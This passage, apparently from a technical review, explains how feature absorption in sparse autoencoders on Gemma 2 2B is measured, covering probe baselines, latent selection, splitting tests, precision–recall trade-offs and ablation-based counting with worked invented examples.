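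The probe should now fail on the test tokens. If a share π of the tokens have positive labels and a classifier's predictions are unrelated to those labels, its expected F1 is at most about 2π/(1 + π), which it reaches by always predicting "yes". For an average letter, π is 1/26 and the limit is about 0.07. A clearly higher score points to a leak between training and test data, provided the test set has enough examples to rule out chance. A high score on the training tokens alone would instead show how much the probe can memorise.

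One should also rerun the search for the best latent on the shuffled labels, because a search through thousands of candidates can turn up a strong match by chance. However, shuffling cannot show whether a match depends on what the SAE learned in training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that classifiers built on a few SAE latents stayed accurate when the researchers set core parts of the SAE at random and never trained them. With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept. These correlations are real and can hold up on new text, so detecting them requires a comparison with a partly random SAE or with randomly chosen latents.

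An untrained alternative can come close to a trained SAE. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tests a set of directions taken from the matrix that Gemma 3 4B uses to turn activations into next-token scores. On four text-classification datasets, the best single direction had an accuracy of 0.837, compared with 0.891 for the best single SAE latent. A good score for one latent is therefore due less to the SAE's training than it seems.

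If the probe is weak, it makes sense to drop the concept. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) averages absorption only over letters whose probe has an F1 above 0.6. This threshold is lenient, because a probe with a precision and recall of 0.6 is wrong in two out of five of its detections, which leaves little reason to trust its direction. The threshold also tends to exclude rare letters, because their F1 is lower even when the probe separates them equally well. Two studies may report different absorption rates only because they exclude different letters, so each should list the excluded letters with its result.

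### SAE classifiers against probes on other tasks

Studies commonly find that a latent performs worse than a probe, on many tasks besides spelling. The broadest evidence comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, on subjects from front-page headlines to the sport an athlete plays. They worked mainly with layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Their SAE classifiers were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents that best separated the training examples. They compared these with five methods trained directly on activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

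They tested whether SAEs would help someone who already had the other methods. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data, first with the SAE classifiers among the candidates and then without. With up to 1,024 training examples, they chose an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including the SAE classifiers slightly lowered average performance.

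The researchers then tried conditions in which SAEs should do better, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful latents should overfit less than one that uses thousands of raw dimensions. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, the SAE classifiers brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. They also did worse than logistic regression when the test examples were of a different kind from the training examples.

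One of these failures shows how a latent can have low recall without absorption. A single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC dropped to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The latent had apparently learned only the English phrase, so its label was too broad. Calling this absorption would require showing that another latent supplied a general "living room" direction on the French text.

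The choice of baseline can change the result of a comparison. Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE classifiers on a biology task, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token, so they tested Anthropic's approach on 60 of their datasets.

| SAE classifier reads | Competing methods read | SAE classifier wins |
|---|---|---|
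| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest activation over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| The better of the two | Last token, or a learned weighting of all tokens | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent gain disappeared once the competing methods could also read the whole prompt. In a blog post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say this happened repeatedly, with promising SAE results vanishing whenever they worked hard on the baseline.

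Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion by studying one task in depth, the detection of harmful intent described earlier. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, including two jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) that were absent from training. The linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the test prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap between them and the linear probe. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and negative findings from other groups.

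Their data also let us divide the gap, because they trained a second linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction â instead of the activation a. Its AUC was only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on the new ones. Absorption cannot cause that part of the loss, because it keeps the concept's direction in the reconstruction. Absorption could contribute to the remaining gap, between the probe on the reconstruction and the single latent, as could splitting and concepts that were never a single feature.

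The probes benefited from the SAE in one respect. The team learned from the SAE latents that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and it corrected such differences before training either kind of classifier. Without that correction, the probe might have learned to detect question marks.

Gallifant and colleagues (2025), however, found that classifiers using all of an SAE's latents beat probes on safety-related datasets, although their probes read only one token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that the two sets of findings need not conflict, because the studies differ in how they combine tokens, select latents and construct baselines. It warns against attributing the disagreement to any one of these differences. Newer designs have changed little so far. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) presents a type of SAE that beats the available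 alternatives on SAEBench's classification tasks, but only marginally on Kantamneni's 113 datasets.

In all of these studies, the language model's true features are unknown, so SAEs might do worse than probes only because some labels are wrong or some labeled concepts aren't real features. *SynthSAEBench* rules out both explanations by using artificial data with known features. The best SAE design still reached an average F1 of only about 0.88, while linear probes for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974. The probes' average AUC was 0.9999, so they ranked examples almost perfectly, and most of their shortfall in F1 came from where the decision threshold was set.

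## Choosing the main latents and scoring precision and recall

A trained probe sets the standard for a concept such as "starts with S", but an SAE's latents are unlabeled. The researcher has to search 16,000 or more of them for the one or few that detect words starting with S. Choosing the wrong latent makes the later measurements unreliable, because a latent unrelated to S will miss most of these words, and those misses could be mistaken for absorption.

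### Matching a latent to a concept

The simpler method compares directions. If a latent's encoder row e and the probe's weight vector w detect the same thing, they should point roughly the same way. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues calculate the cosine similarity

cos(e, w) = e·w / (‖e‖ ‖w‖)

for every latent in the SAE and choose the latent with the highest value.

They use the encoder because precision and recall concern when a latent fires, not what it adds to the reconstruction. The encoder also leaves a wider gap between the parent latent and absorbing latents. Under full absorption in the two-feature proof, the parent latent's encoder has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent feature, and the absorbing child latent's encoder has a cosine of 0. The decoder cosines are 1 and 0.71, so the parent latent still ranks first, but by a smaller margin.

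The other method is k-sparse probing, which *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) applied to the neurons of language models. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights. Testing every possible set of k units (neurons or latents) takes too long, since 16,000 latents form about 128 million pairs. Researchers therefore score each unit, keep the top k and train a logistic regression on those alone. The score can be the difference between a unit's average activations on positive and negative examples, the mutual information between its activation and the label, or the size of its weight in a probe with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to zero.

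Chanin and colleagues use the L1 version. With k = 1, they choose the latent with the highest positive weight, because a latent with a large negative weight fires on words without the letter.

On the Gemma Scope SAEs for layers 0 to 9, the two methods gave nearly identical F1 scores at every layer and L0, probably because most letters have one or two latents that are far more similar to the probe than the others, so any sensible method would find them. The researchers chose cosine similarity because it takes less computation. Where the methods disagree about a letter, both latents are worth inspecting, since the SAE may have split the letter across several latents or may have no clear detector for it.

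One can also choose the latent with the highest F1 for each label, as *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) does with labelled photographs. This method always returns a latent, even when the best match is poor. For the label "sports ball", for example, the top four images for one SAE's best latent all showed tennis.

Recall alone is a bad basis for choosing the main latents, because a latent that fires on everything has perfect recall. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, describe a latent that fired on about 20% of their test tokens and had no meaning they could identify. For most of the more specific latents, it was active almost every time they fired, so judged by recall, it looked like their parent. Anthropic's 2024 test of recall had the same problem. The latent that fired on the most brain-science passages seemed to respond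 to descriptions of experiments on people, and nobody could interpret the one that fired on the most passages about transit infrastructure.

Some concepts have no matching latent. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted one kind of measurement error with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the study's tests for it. An absorption rate would mean little for such a concept, because there is no general latent that could fail to activate.

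Chanin and colleagues also tested whether the model uses their chosen latents. They set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero, raised the latent for a random other letter to its average level on words with that letter, and measured how the model's answer changed. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, much of the model's confidence moved to the new letter on average, but the effect varied widely, with some tokens switching completely and others not changing at all. Absorption could explain some of the failures, since setting a latent to zero does nothing if it is already inactive, but the experiment did not test this.

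### Telling splitting from absorption

Sometimes the right detector is a pair of latents. In the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 0 with a width of 16,000 and an L0 of 105, two latents align with the probe for L. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". If a researcher scored latent 7112 alone, the capitalised tokens would count as misses and look like absorption, even though the SAE has a latent for them that is easy to interpret.

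To avoid this, Chanin and colleagues add latents one at a time.

1. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to the activations of all latents, and rank the latents by the size of their weights.
2. Train a new logistic regression on the top latent alone, then on the top two, and so on, recording the F1 score each time.
3. Keep the top latent, and keep each further latent only if adding it raises F1 by more than 0.03.

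The remaining latents are the main latents. Chanin and colleagues increase k up to 15, while *SAEBench* uses the same threshold but stops at k = 10.

For L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one added less than 0.01. For N, no additional latent raised F1 by as much as 0.01, so N has one main latent. Chanin and colleagues describe these F1 curves as typical. Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 would separate them well, and 0.03 is the middle of that range.

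The test works because an absorbing latent usually covers too few tokens to raise F1 much. In an invented example, 500 of 5,000 test tokens start with S. The best latent fires on 400 of the 500 and on 20 other tokens, which gives an F1 of 0.870. If we add a latent for "short" that fires on four of the missed tokens, and count a detection when either latent fires, F1 rises only to 0.874. To raise F1 by more than 0.03, the new latent would have to fire on at least 26 of the missed tokens, about 5% of all S-tokens, without adding any errors.

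The test therefore sorts latents by how much they cover, which is only a proxy for whether they represent a part of the concept that people would recognise or an arbitrary exception. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* describes a borderline case in an SAE with about 4,000 latents. The latent it matched to S missed 682 S-tokens, and 306 of them went to a latent for the fragment "st". One could call this splitting, because "starts with st" is a recognisable part of "starts with S", or absorption, because nothing about the general latent suggests that it skips "st" words. The 0.03 rule decides such cases by coverage alone. It can also reject recognisable parts. If an SAE divides a concept into a hundred of them, all equal in size, none after the first will pass.

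The threshold for choosing main latents affects the absorption count because a main latent cannot also be an absorbing latent. A lower threshold selects more main latents and leaves fewer misses that could count as absorption, so two studies with different thresholds can report different absorption rates for the same SAE.

Noise is another reason not to rely on one run. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench's general k-sparse probing test five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. At k = 1, two single-run scores had to differ by 0.035 before the difference was reliable. That figure is for average accuracy on other classification tasks, so it does not apply directly to first letters, where the F1 scores before and after adding a latent also share the same tokens. But it is about as large as the splitting threshold. Using 113 datasets instead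 of five and setting penalties by cross-validation lowered the figure to 0.004. For a borderline letter, it makes sense to repeat the splitting test with several seeds and report how often the extra latent passes.

### Reading the errors in the invented example

Suppose the probe in the invented example catches 480 of the 500 S-tokens and wrongly accepts 10 of the other 4,500.

| Detector | S-tokens caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
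|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 480 of 500 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Main latent | 400 of 500 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The latent is nearly as precise as the probe, so most of the gap in F1 comes from recall. To interpret the gap, we need to know whether both detectors miss the same tokens. Suppose the probe catches 85 of the latent's 100 misses. The 500 S-tokens then divide as follows.

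| | Latent fires | Latent silent |
|---|---|---|
| Probe catches the token | 395 | 85 |
| Probe misses the token | 5 | 15 |

The 85 tokens that only the probe detects are the candidates for absorption. The absorption rate is a share of the probe's 480 correct detections, so it cannot exceed 85/480, or about 18%.

The 15 tokens that both miss are not evidence of absorption, because the model may not represent their first letter clearly. They are still worth reading, because a pattern such as many foreign words or very short fragments could point to a gap in the probe's training data. The probe is wrong on the five tokens that only the latent catches.

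The 20 tokens may show that the false alarms occur because the latent stands for something slightly broader than its label, responds to several unrelated things, or sometimes fires weakly for no clear reason. *A Geometric View* found a consistent pattern of overly broad latents in 36 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. The latents it matched to letters often fired on tokens with the letter in second place or a little later, and the latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Only 5% of its matches corresponded closely to the letter. Its selection rule exaggerates the problem because it picks the most selective latent that fires on at least 70% of a letter's tokens, which excludes narrow latents with few false alarms. Still, if the false alarms have something in common, the label may need to change before anyone interprets the misses.

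Low recall also has several possible causes, any of which would produce the same 85 tokens. The probe may rely on a shortcut, as it may have with the Indonesian verbs. The latent may represent a narrower concept than its label, like the English-only latent for "living room". The SAE may also have failed to reconstruct the "starts with S" direction on some tokens, in which case no latent supplies that direction and none has absorbed it.

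Recall is a poor guide to how much an SAE absorbs. Across the 36 SAEs in *A Geometric View*, the absorption rate had a correlation of only 0.15 with the share of tokens that the main latent missed, so ranking SAEs by recall would be almost no help in identifying which absorb most. The absorption rate had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of tokens where the main latent missed the feature and another latent represented it instead. This figure is less informative because it is high partly by definition, as absorption requires another latent to represent the feature. To find out how many of the 85 tokens involve absorption, a researcher has to test the other latents that fire on them, for instance by switching those latents off.

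### What the scores look like on real SAEs

Researchers tested the precision of latents well before they tested recall. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic's study of a one-layer transformer, compared a few latents with proxies, which are formulas that estimate from the text alone whether a concept is present. The proxy for DNA sequences treated them as random strings of the letters used to write DNA. Such proxies can only be written for simple concepts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which applied SAEs to the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet, instead examined text on which the latents fired. This method can measure precision but not recall.

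When the team measured recall in July 2024, the latents it had presented did not activate on most of the relevant passages. Each was among the most responsive 10% of latents for its concept, and some ranked far higher, so they were not unusually bad choices. Chanin and colleagues describe recall at that point as worse than expected and poorly understood.

"A is for Absorption" used exact labels to score the best latent for each of the 26 letters in every Gemma Scope residual-stream SAE of width 16,000 or 65,000 for Gemma 2 2B. Scores varied widely, but no SAE matched the probe. Even the S latent that misses "short" had an F1 of only 0.81, although its top examples look entirely convincing.

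The balance between a latent's precision and recall depended strongly on the SAE's L0. Latents in low-L0 SAEs tended to have high precision and low recall, while those in high-L0 SAEs tended to have low precision and high recall. Some latents were so unbalanced that either score alone would have been misleading, so the researchers used F1 as their main score.

*SynthSAEBench* found the same trade-off on artificial data in five SAE designs with L0 values from 15 to 45, so the trade-off does not depend on wrong labels or badly chosen concepts. Tian and colleagues saw a weaker version in 29 wider Gemma Scope SAEs, where latents became slightly more sensitive as L0 rose. Their method does not use fixed concepts, so it is a fairly independent check.

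The theory of absorption predicts low recall at low L0, but any detector with a strict cut-off also has low recall. A sparse SAE might fail to represent weak signals of every kind, without another latent representing them instead. The missed tokens can help distinguish the two explanations. A strict cut-off should mostly miss tokens on which the probe's own score, w·a + b, is low, whereas absorption should cause misses that cluster in particular words, including some with a high score.

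Average F1 across letters peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these ranges as the best settings, because the best L0 varies by letter. Many letters did best at an L0 of about 30 to 50, but rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0 available.

Some of that difference may arise because F1 depends on how common the letter is. In a made-up example, a strict latent fires on 70% of a letter's tokens and 0.1% of other tokens, as we might expect at a low L0, while a loose latent fires on 90% of the letter's tokens and 1% of others.

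| Share of tokens with the letter | F1 of the strict latent | F1 of the loose latent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.5% | 0.74 | 0.46 |

The loose latent scores better for the common letter and much worse for the rare one, although neither latent has changed. Z could therefore score best at a low L0 even if SAEs treated it like every other letter. Anyone comparing letters should report precision and recall separately, or test each letter on a sample with the same share of positives.

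### The firing threshold and precision–recall curves

All these scores depend on what counts as firing. A latent usually counts as firing when its activation is above zero, but this rule is stricter for some SAEs than for others. The Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets every response below a learned threshold to zero, so only responses that reach the threshold count. In a plain ReLU SAE, very weak positive responses count too.

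In a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k strongest latents on each token, a latent can be zero because k others were stronger. *A Geometric View* reports that in its TopK SAEs, the general latent usually responded on the tokens it missed, but too weakly to be kept. Researchers can check for this by recording the encoder's output before the selection step. These tokens still count as misses because the latent adds nothing to the reconstruction, but the encoder doesn't have the kind of hole that the proof describes.

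Very weak activations can be spurious. Cao and colleagues examined a latent that fired mainly on expressions of time, such as "weekdays", "today" and "morning", but also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat". With a cut-off at zero, a latent for party names seemed to be a special case of the time latent, because the time latent was active whenever the party latent was. *SynthSAEBench* suggests that this is a general difficulty. Increasing the variation in the strengths of its artificial features lowered F1 for every SAE design, because weak genuine signals became hard to tell from the noise of overlapping directions.

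A higher cut-off removes some of these errors but lowers recall. In the invented example, raising it might leave the latent with 385 correct detections and 8 false alarms. Its precision is then 0.98, the same as the probe's, and its recall is 0.77 against the probe's 0.96. Comparing recall at equal precision is fairer than comparing F1 scores, because the same proportion of each detector's detections are false.

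A precision–recall curve shows this trade-off by plotting precision against recall at every cut-off, from the highest down. A probe gives every token a different score, so its curve runs smoothly to a recall of 1. The latent's curve stops at a recall of 0.80, where the cut-off reaches zero. Catching the remaining 100 S-tokens would require accepting all 5,000 tokens, which would lower precision to 0.10. A curve that ends abruptly at a recall well below the probe's indicates missed examples.

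The area under this curve summarises it in one number. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses this area for image classification, where a detector for one of 1,000 kinds of object has far more negatives than positives. It also reveals misses better than the AUC discussed earlier. The invented latent can have an AUC of about 0.90, but the area under its precision–recall curve is at most 0.82. The second figure comes from multiplying each gain in recall by the precision at that step and adding the results. Drawing a straight line from the last real point to the end of the curve would raise the area to about 0.91, because the line passes through combinations of precision and recall that no cut-off on the latent produces.

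A k-sparse probe can be accurate even when its latents have low precision or recall. Studies such as *Feature Hedging* (2025) compare SAEs by the accuracy of the best single latent. The small classifier on top of that latent learns its own cut-off, and Chanin points out that the score does not penalise a latent for firing too often. A probe with more latents can also hide the main latent's misses, because it can include the absorbing latents and use them to recover the missed tokens. On artificial data, 16-latent probes for single features were more than 99% accurate with almost every SAE, including many whose latents matched the true features rather poorly.

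The cut-off for full-absorption candidates should stay at zero, because a higher one would add tokens on which the main latent fires weakly. Some of these tokens are cases of partial absorption, but on others the model represents the concept weakly, and the latent's activation alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

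## Counting absorption by ablation

To count one of the 85 candidates in the invented example as absorbed, a researcher has to show that another latent supplies the "starts with S" direction there, and ideally that the model depends on it. The researcher can get evidence of that dependence through ablation, which means setting a latent to zero and measuring how the model's output changes. Chanin and colleagues based their absorption rate on this test after studying one word in detail.

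### The word "short"

In the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B (width 16,000, L0 of 59), latent 6510 is the "starts with S" detector, with an F1 of 0.81. On a prompt containing "snake", "soggy", "steam", "short", "soccer" and "sax", it fired on every word except "short". Latent 1085 fired on "short" instead, as it does on most spellings of that word.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe direction for the letter S, compared with 0.52 for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S-words. Multiplying relative strength by cosine similarity gives 5 × 0.12 = 0.60 for latent 1085 and 1 × 0.52 = 0.52 for latent 6510, so "short" receives about as much of the probe direction as any other S-word.

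Chanin and colleagues then had the model name the word's first letter and measured the effect of ablating each latent at the position of "short". Ablating latent 1085 lowered the model's score for S, relative to the other letters, by more than 6 logits. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. A drop of 6 logits makes S about 400 times less likely relative to a typical other letter. Every other latent had an effect of less than 0.5 logits.

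That result has a second possible explanation. Latent 1085 stands for a whole word, and the model needs the word's identity to spell it. Ablating the latent at layer 3 might ruin the answer only because later layers no longer receive that identity, in which case the probe direction would be irrelevant.

To test this, Chanin and colleagues removed the probe direction from the latent's decoder direction d,

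d′ = d − (d·ŵ)ŵ,

where ŵ is the probe direction scaled to length 1, and repeated the ablation with d′. Latent 1085 no longer had a significant effect and dropped out of the ten most influential latents. With a cosine of 0.12, the part they removed makes up only 0.12², or about 1.4%, of the squared length of d. The other 98.6% includes whatever else the latent represents about the word, and ablating it made no significant difference to the first letter.

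So losing the word's identity does not explain the effect. But if the probe learned a mixture of correlated features, the test can't identify which part of the probe direction the model uses.

### Measuring the effect of one latent

The ablation procedure comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, who used it to find the latents a small language model relies on for tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. They write the activation as a = â + ε, where ε is the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and insert this sum into the model in place of a. Since the sum equals a, the model's output stays the same. Ablating latent i then changes the activation to

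a − fᵢdᵢ,

where fᵢ is the latent's activation and dᵢ its decoder direction.

Leaving out ε would change the model's answer before any ablation, because the SAE's errors are not negligible. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues used, errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the activation variance. The other latents keep their original values during the ablation, so latent 6510 cannot activate to replace latent 1085, and the measured effect is due to latent 1085 alone.

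For the spelling task, the output has to become a single number. Chanin and colleagues use the logit of the correct capital letter minus the average logit of the other 25:

m = g(correct letter) − average of g(other letters),

where g is the logit at the end of the prompt. The effect of a latent is m before ablation minus m after it, so a positive effect means that the latent supported the right answer. (The paper's pseudocode uses this sign and its plots use the opposite one, which matters to anyone comparing their own results with the plots.)

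Subtracting the average wrong logit can miss a change in the model's answer. If an ablation raised the logit of one wrong letter by 5 and left the other logits unchanged, the model might switch its answer, yet m would fall by only 5/25, or 0.2. Subtracting the highest wrong logit instead would capture the switch. Chanin and colleagues tried both versions on the SAEs for layers 0 to 3 and got nearly the same curve of absorption against L0, with slightly lower rates when they subtracted the average.

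### Estimating many effects at once

Only latents that fire on a token can have an effect, but measuring their effects exactly takes one run of the model per latent, plus one with nothing ablated. At an L0 of 59, that is about 60 runs per token. Chanin and colleagues save time by estimating the effects from gradients, which measure how fast m changes as a latent's activation changes.

The cheapest estimate multiplies a latent's activation by the gradient at that activation:

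effect ≈ fᵢ × ∂m/∂fᵢ.

One backward pass gives this estimate for every latent at once. The estimate is accurate if m changes at a steady rate as the latent shrinks to zero, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose m rises by 0.25 for each unit of a latent's activation up to 24, then levels off, and the latent fires at 50. Ablating the latent would lower m by 6 logits, but the gradient at 50 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero.

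Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between zero and the actual activation. Marks and colleagues use ten points, which in the example are 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 45. The gradient is 0.25 at five of them and zero at the rest, so the average is 0.125 and the estimate is 50 × 0.125 = 6.25, close to the true 6. Marks and colleagues found the single-gradient estimate accurate in most of the model but too low in the early layers of the residual stream, where integrated gradients were significantly better. The SAE with the "short" latent is in an early layer.

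*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared gradient-based estimates with real ablations of single latents in four language models. Among ablations that changed the output, the estimate had the right sign in 91% of cases for Gemma 2 2B and in 92% to 97% for the other three models.

Counting absorption requires accurate effect sizes as well as the right signs, because a token passes or fails on the size of an effect. Guo and colleagues also pushed activations along latents' decoder directions by set amounts. When the push was as large as the latent's highest activation, the real effect differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate for 4% to 24% of the latents they had selected, depending on the model. An ablation can be a change of that size. Integrated gradients should be more accurate, but it is still sensible to run exact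 ablations on tokens that only just pass or fail. Each token needs only three runs of the model: one unchanged, one without the top latent and one without the runner-up.

### The counting procedure

For each letter, the full procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the main latents with the splitting test, adding a latent only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Take the test tokens that start with the letter, and keep those that the probe classifies correctly and on which every main latent is at zero. If more than 200 remain, draw a random sample of 200.
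3. Put each of these tokens into the spelling prompt and estimate the effect on m of ablating each latent at the token's position.
4. Find the latent with the largest effect. Count the token as absorbed if this latent's cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025 and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of the letter's tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

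In symbols,

absorption rate = absorptions / true positives of the probe.

When step 2 draws a sample, the count has to be scaled up to the full set of candidates before the division. If a letter has 500 candidates and 40 of the 200 sampled tokens pass, the estimate is 100 absorptions, with a standard error of about 11. The sampling error is small for a single letter and smaller for an average over all 26 letters.

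### What the thresholds do

Chanin and colleagues chose the two thresholds in step 4 by inspecting cases by hand. For each threshold, they give a range of values that they expect to produce similar results.

| Condition | Threshold | Range expected to work as well | Typical absorbing latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with the probe | 0.025 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Lead over the next latent's effect | 1.0 | 0.5 to 3.0 | More than 5 |

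They describe the cosine threshold as a filter that takes little compute and removes latents with no connection to the letter, but the filter is loose. The cosine similarity between two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or about 0.021. Roughly one direction in nine would exceed 0.025 by chance, while fewer than one in a hundred would exceed 0.05, so the upper end of the range is safer for anyone using the cosine as evidence. The "short" latent's cosine of 0.12 is far above what chance would produce.

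Requiring the top latent to lead the runner-up by at least 1.0 ensures that one latent clearly dominates. It also guarantees that the top latent's effect is at least 1.0, because a latent that doesn't fire has an effect of zero, so the runner-up's effect is never below zero. The exact lead required hardly matters in the typical cases that Chanin and colleagues describe, where the top latent's effect is above 6 and the rest are below 0.5. It would matter for a model whose logits are spread less widely, because the threshold is a fixed number of logits, not a share of the model's preference for the right letter. Reporting the absorption rate at thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0 would show whether it is stable for a new model.

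Neither condition can replace the other. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked the latents of one SAE for Gemma 2 9B by how closely their decoder directions aligned with a probe for true and false statements, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 200 latents in each ranking had only 22 in common, though about two would be expected by chance. Ablating 16 latents that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for 16 random latents.

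Some of that gap arises because alignment doesn't measure how strongly a latent fires. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 latents using both alignment and activation, ablating them changed 17.6% of answers. The absorption procedure avoids the worst of this problem because it examines one token at a time, and a latent that doesn't fire on a token has no effect there. Still, a latent that fires on a missed token and aligns somewhat with the probe may contribute nothing to the model's answer.

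### The rate and its denominator

Suppose 30 of the 85 candidates in the invented S example pass both conditions. The probe classifies 480 S-tokens correctly, so the absorption rate is 30/480, or 6.25%.

The same 30 tokens make up 35% of the 85 misses that the probe catches, and 30% of all 100 tokens that the main latent misses. These figures answer different questions. The rate of 6.25% estimates how often someone who uses the latent as a detector will miss a token because of absorption. The 35% measures how much of the latent's shortfall against the probe absorption explains. The two are connected by the miss rate:

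30/480 = 85/480 × 30/85, or 6.25% = 17.7% × 35.3%.

Changing the denominator can reverse a comparison. Imagine a second SAE whose S latent misses fewer tokens.

| | First SAE | Second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Misses that the probe catches | 85 | 40 |
| Of these, absorbed | 30 | 20 |
| Absorbed, as a share of the probe's 480 detections | 6.25% | 4.2% |
| Absorbed, as a share of the misses | 35% | 50% |

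The second SAE absorbs fewer S-tokens, but absorption accounts for a larger share of its misses. Reporting only the last row would make the better detector look worse. Publishing the three counts (480, 85 and 30 for the first SAE) lets readers calculate either figure.

In the first SAE, 55 misses remain unexplained. Tokens that fail the test may still involve absorption, so it helps to record which condition each one failed. If two latents both had large effects, they may share the direction. If one latent dominated but had a cosine near zero, the model probably relied on it for something other than the letter. If no latent had much effect, the direction may lie in the error term ε, which means that the SAE failed to capture it. Marks and colleagues estimate the effect of ε in the same way as a latent's, and doing so here would identify those tokens.

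### Tasks and layers where ablation fails

Ablation can only reduce a preference the model already has, so the model must be able to do the task, and the prompt must elicit a single-token answer. Gemma 2 2B names first letters reliably. A less reliable model has a weaker preference for the correct letter, so ablation can reduce it less, and fewer latents can reach a lead of 1.0 in ablation effect.

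In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, the blogger kubadvorak measured first-letter absorption at different levels of task accuracy. As accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, the ablation-based rate rose from 1.1% to 3.0%. A projection-based measure stayed near 0.60, which suggests that the model's performance changed and not how the SAE represented letters. Two ablation-based rates are therefore comparable only if the model does the task about equally well each time. The two measures can still differ when accuracy is high, since kubadvorak also found that they disagreed about capitalisation, which the larger Gemma 2 9B identified 91% of the time.

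The method also stops working at around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, once attention has copied the first-letter information from the word's position to another. Chanin and colleagues located this layer on a sample prompt by patching, replacing the activation at one position and layer and checking how the output changes. They therefore report rates only for layers 0 to 17 of the model's 26. An SAE at layer 20 would score close to zero however much it absorbed, which would look like a good result to someone unaware of the limit. The boundary will differ for other models and tasks, so a researcher has to find it before choosing which SAEs to test. *SAEBench* cites the restriction to early and middle layers as a drawback of the ablation test and uses projection instead.

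Compute is also a limitation, because even with gradients, each candidate token needs its own set of passes through the language model for every letter and every SAE.

### Absorption that goes uncounted

The procedure counts a token only if a single latent dominates. Suppose that on "short", half of the S direction came from a latent for that word and half from a latent for adjectives of size, and that ablating either one lowered the metric by 3 logits. The top latent's lead would be zero, so the token would not count, even though the main latent is inactive and the other two supply the direction instead. If half of the direction were enough for a correct answer, ablating either latent might have almost no effect, and it would seem that no latent mattered.

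Step 2 excludes partial absorption even earlier, because it requires the main latent to be exactly zero. This works for counting how often the latent fails as a yes-or-no detector, but it is too strict for measuring how much of a feature other latents have absorbed.

Chanin and colleagues conclude that their rate is probably an underestimate and call it a conservative baseline. They designed it to show that absorption happens in real SAEs, and for that purpose, missing some cases was better than including doubtful ones.

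They are probably right about the total, but the rate is not a strict lower bound, because some of the tokens it counts may not be absorbed. The strongest evidence in the "short" case came from repeating the ablation without the probe direction, but the counting procedure omits that test and relies on the cosine filter instead. A latent for some other word could pass with a cosine of 0.03 and a large effect that comes entirely from the word's identity. This is most likely in early layers, where the model may still need the word's identity to compute its spelling. The typical cosines of 0.05 to 0.15 suggest that most counted latents do carry some of the probe direction, but not that this part causes the effect.

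Repeating the second test on all or a sample of the counted tokens would show how large the problem is. If 27 of the 30 absorptions in the S example lost their effect once the probe direction was removed, both tests would support a rate of 27/480, or 5.6%, and the other three tokens would need a different explanation.

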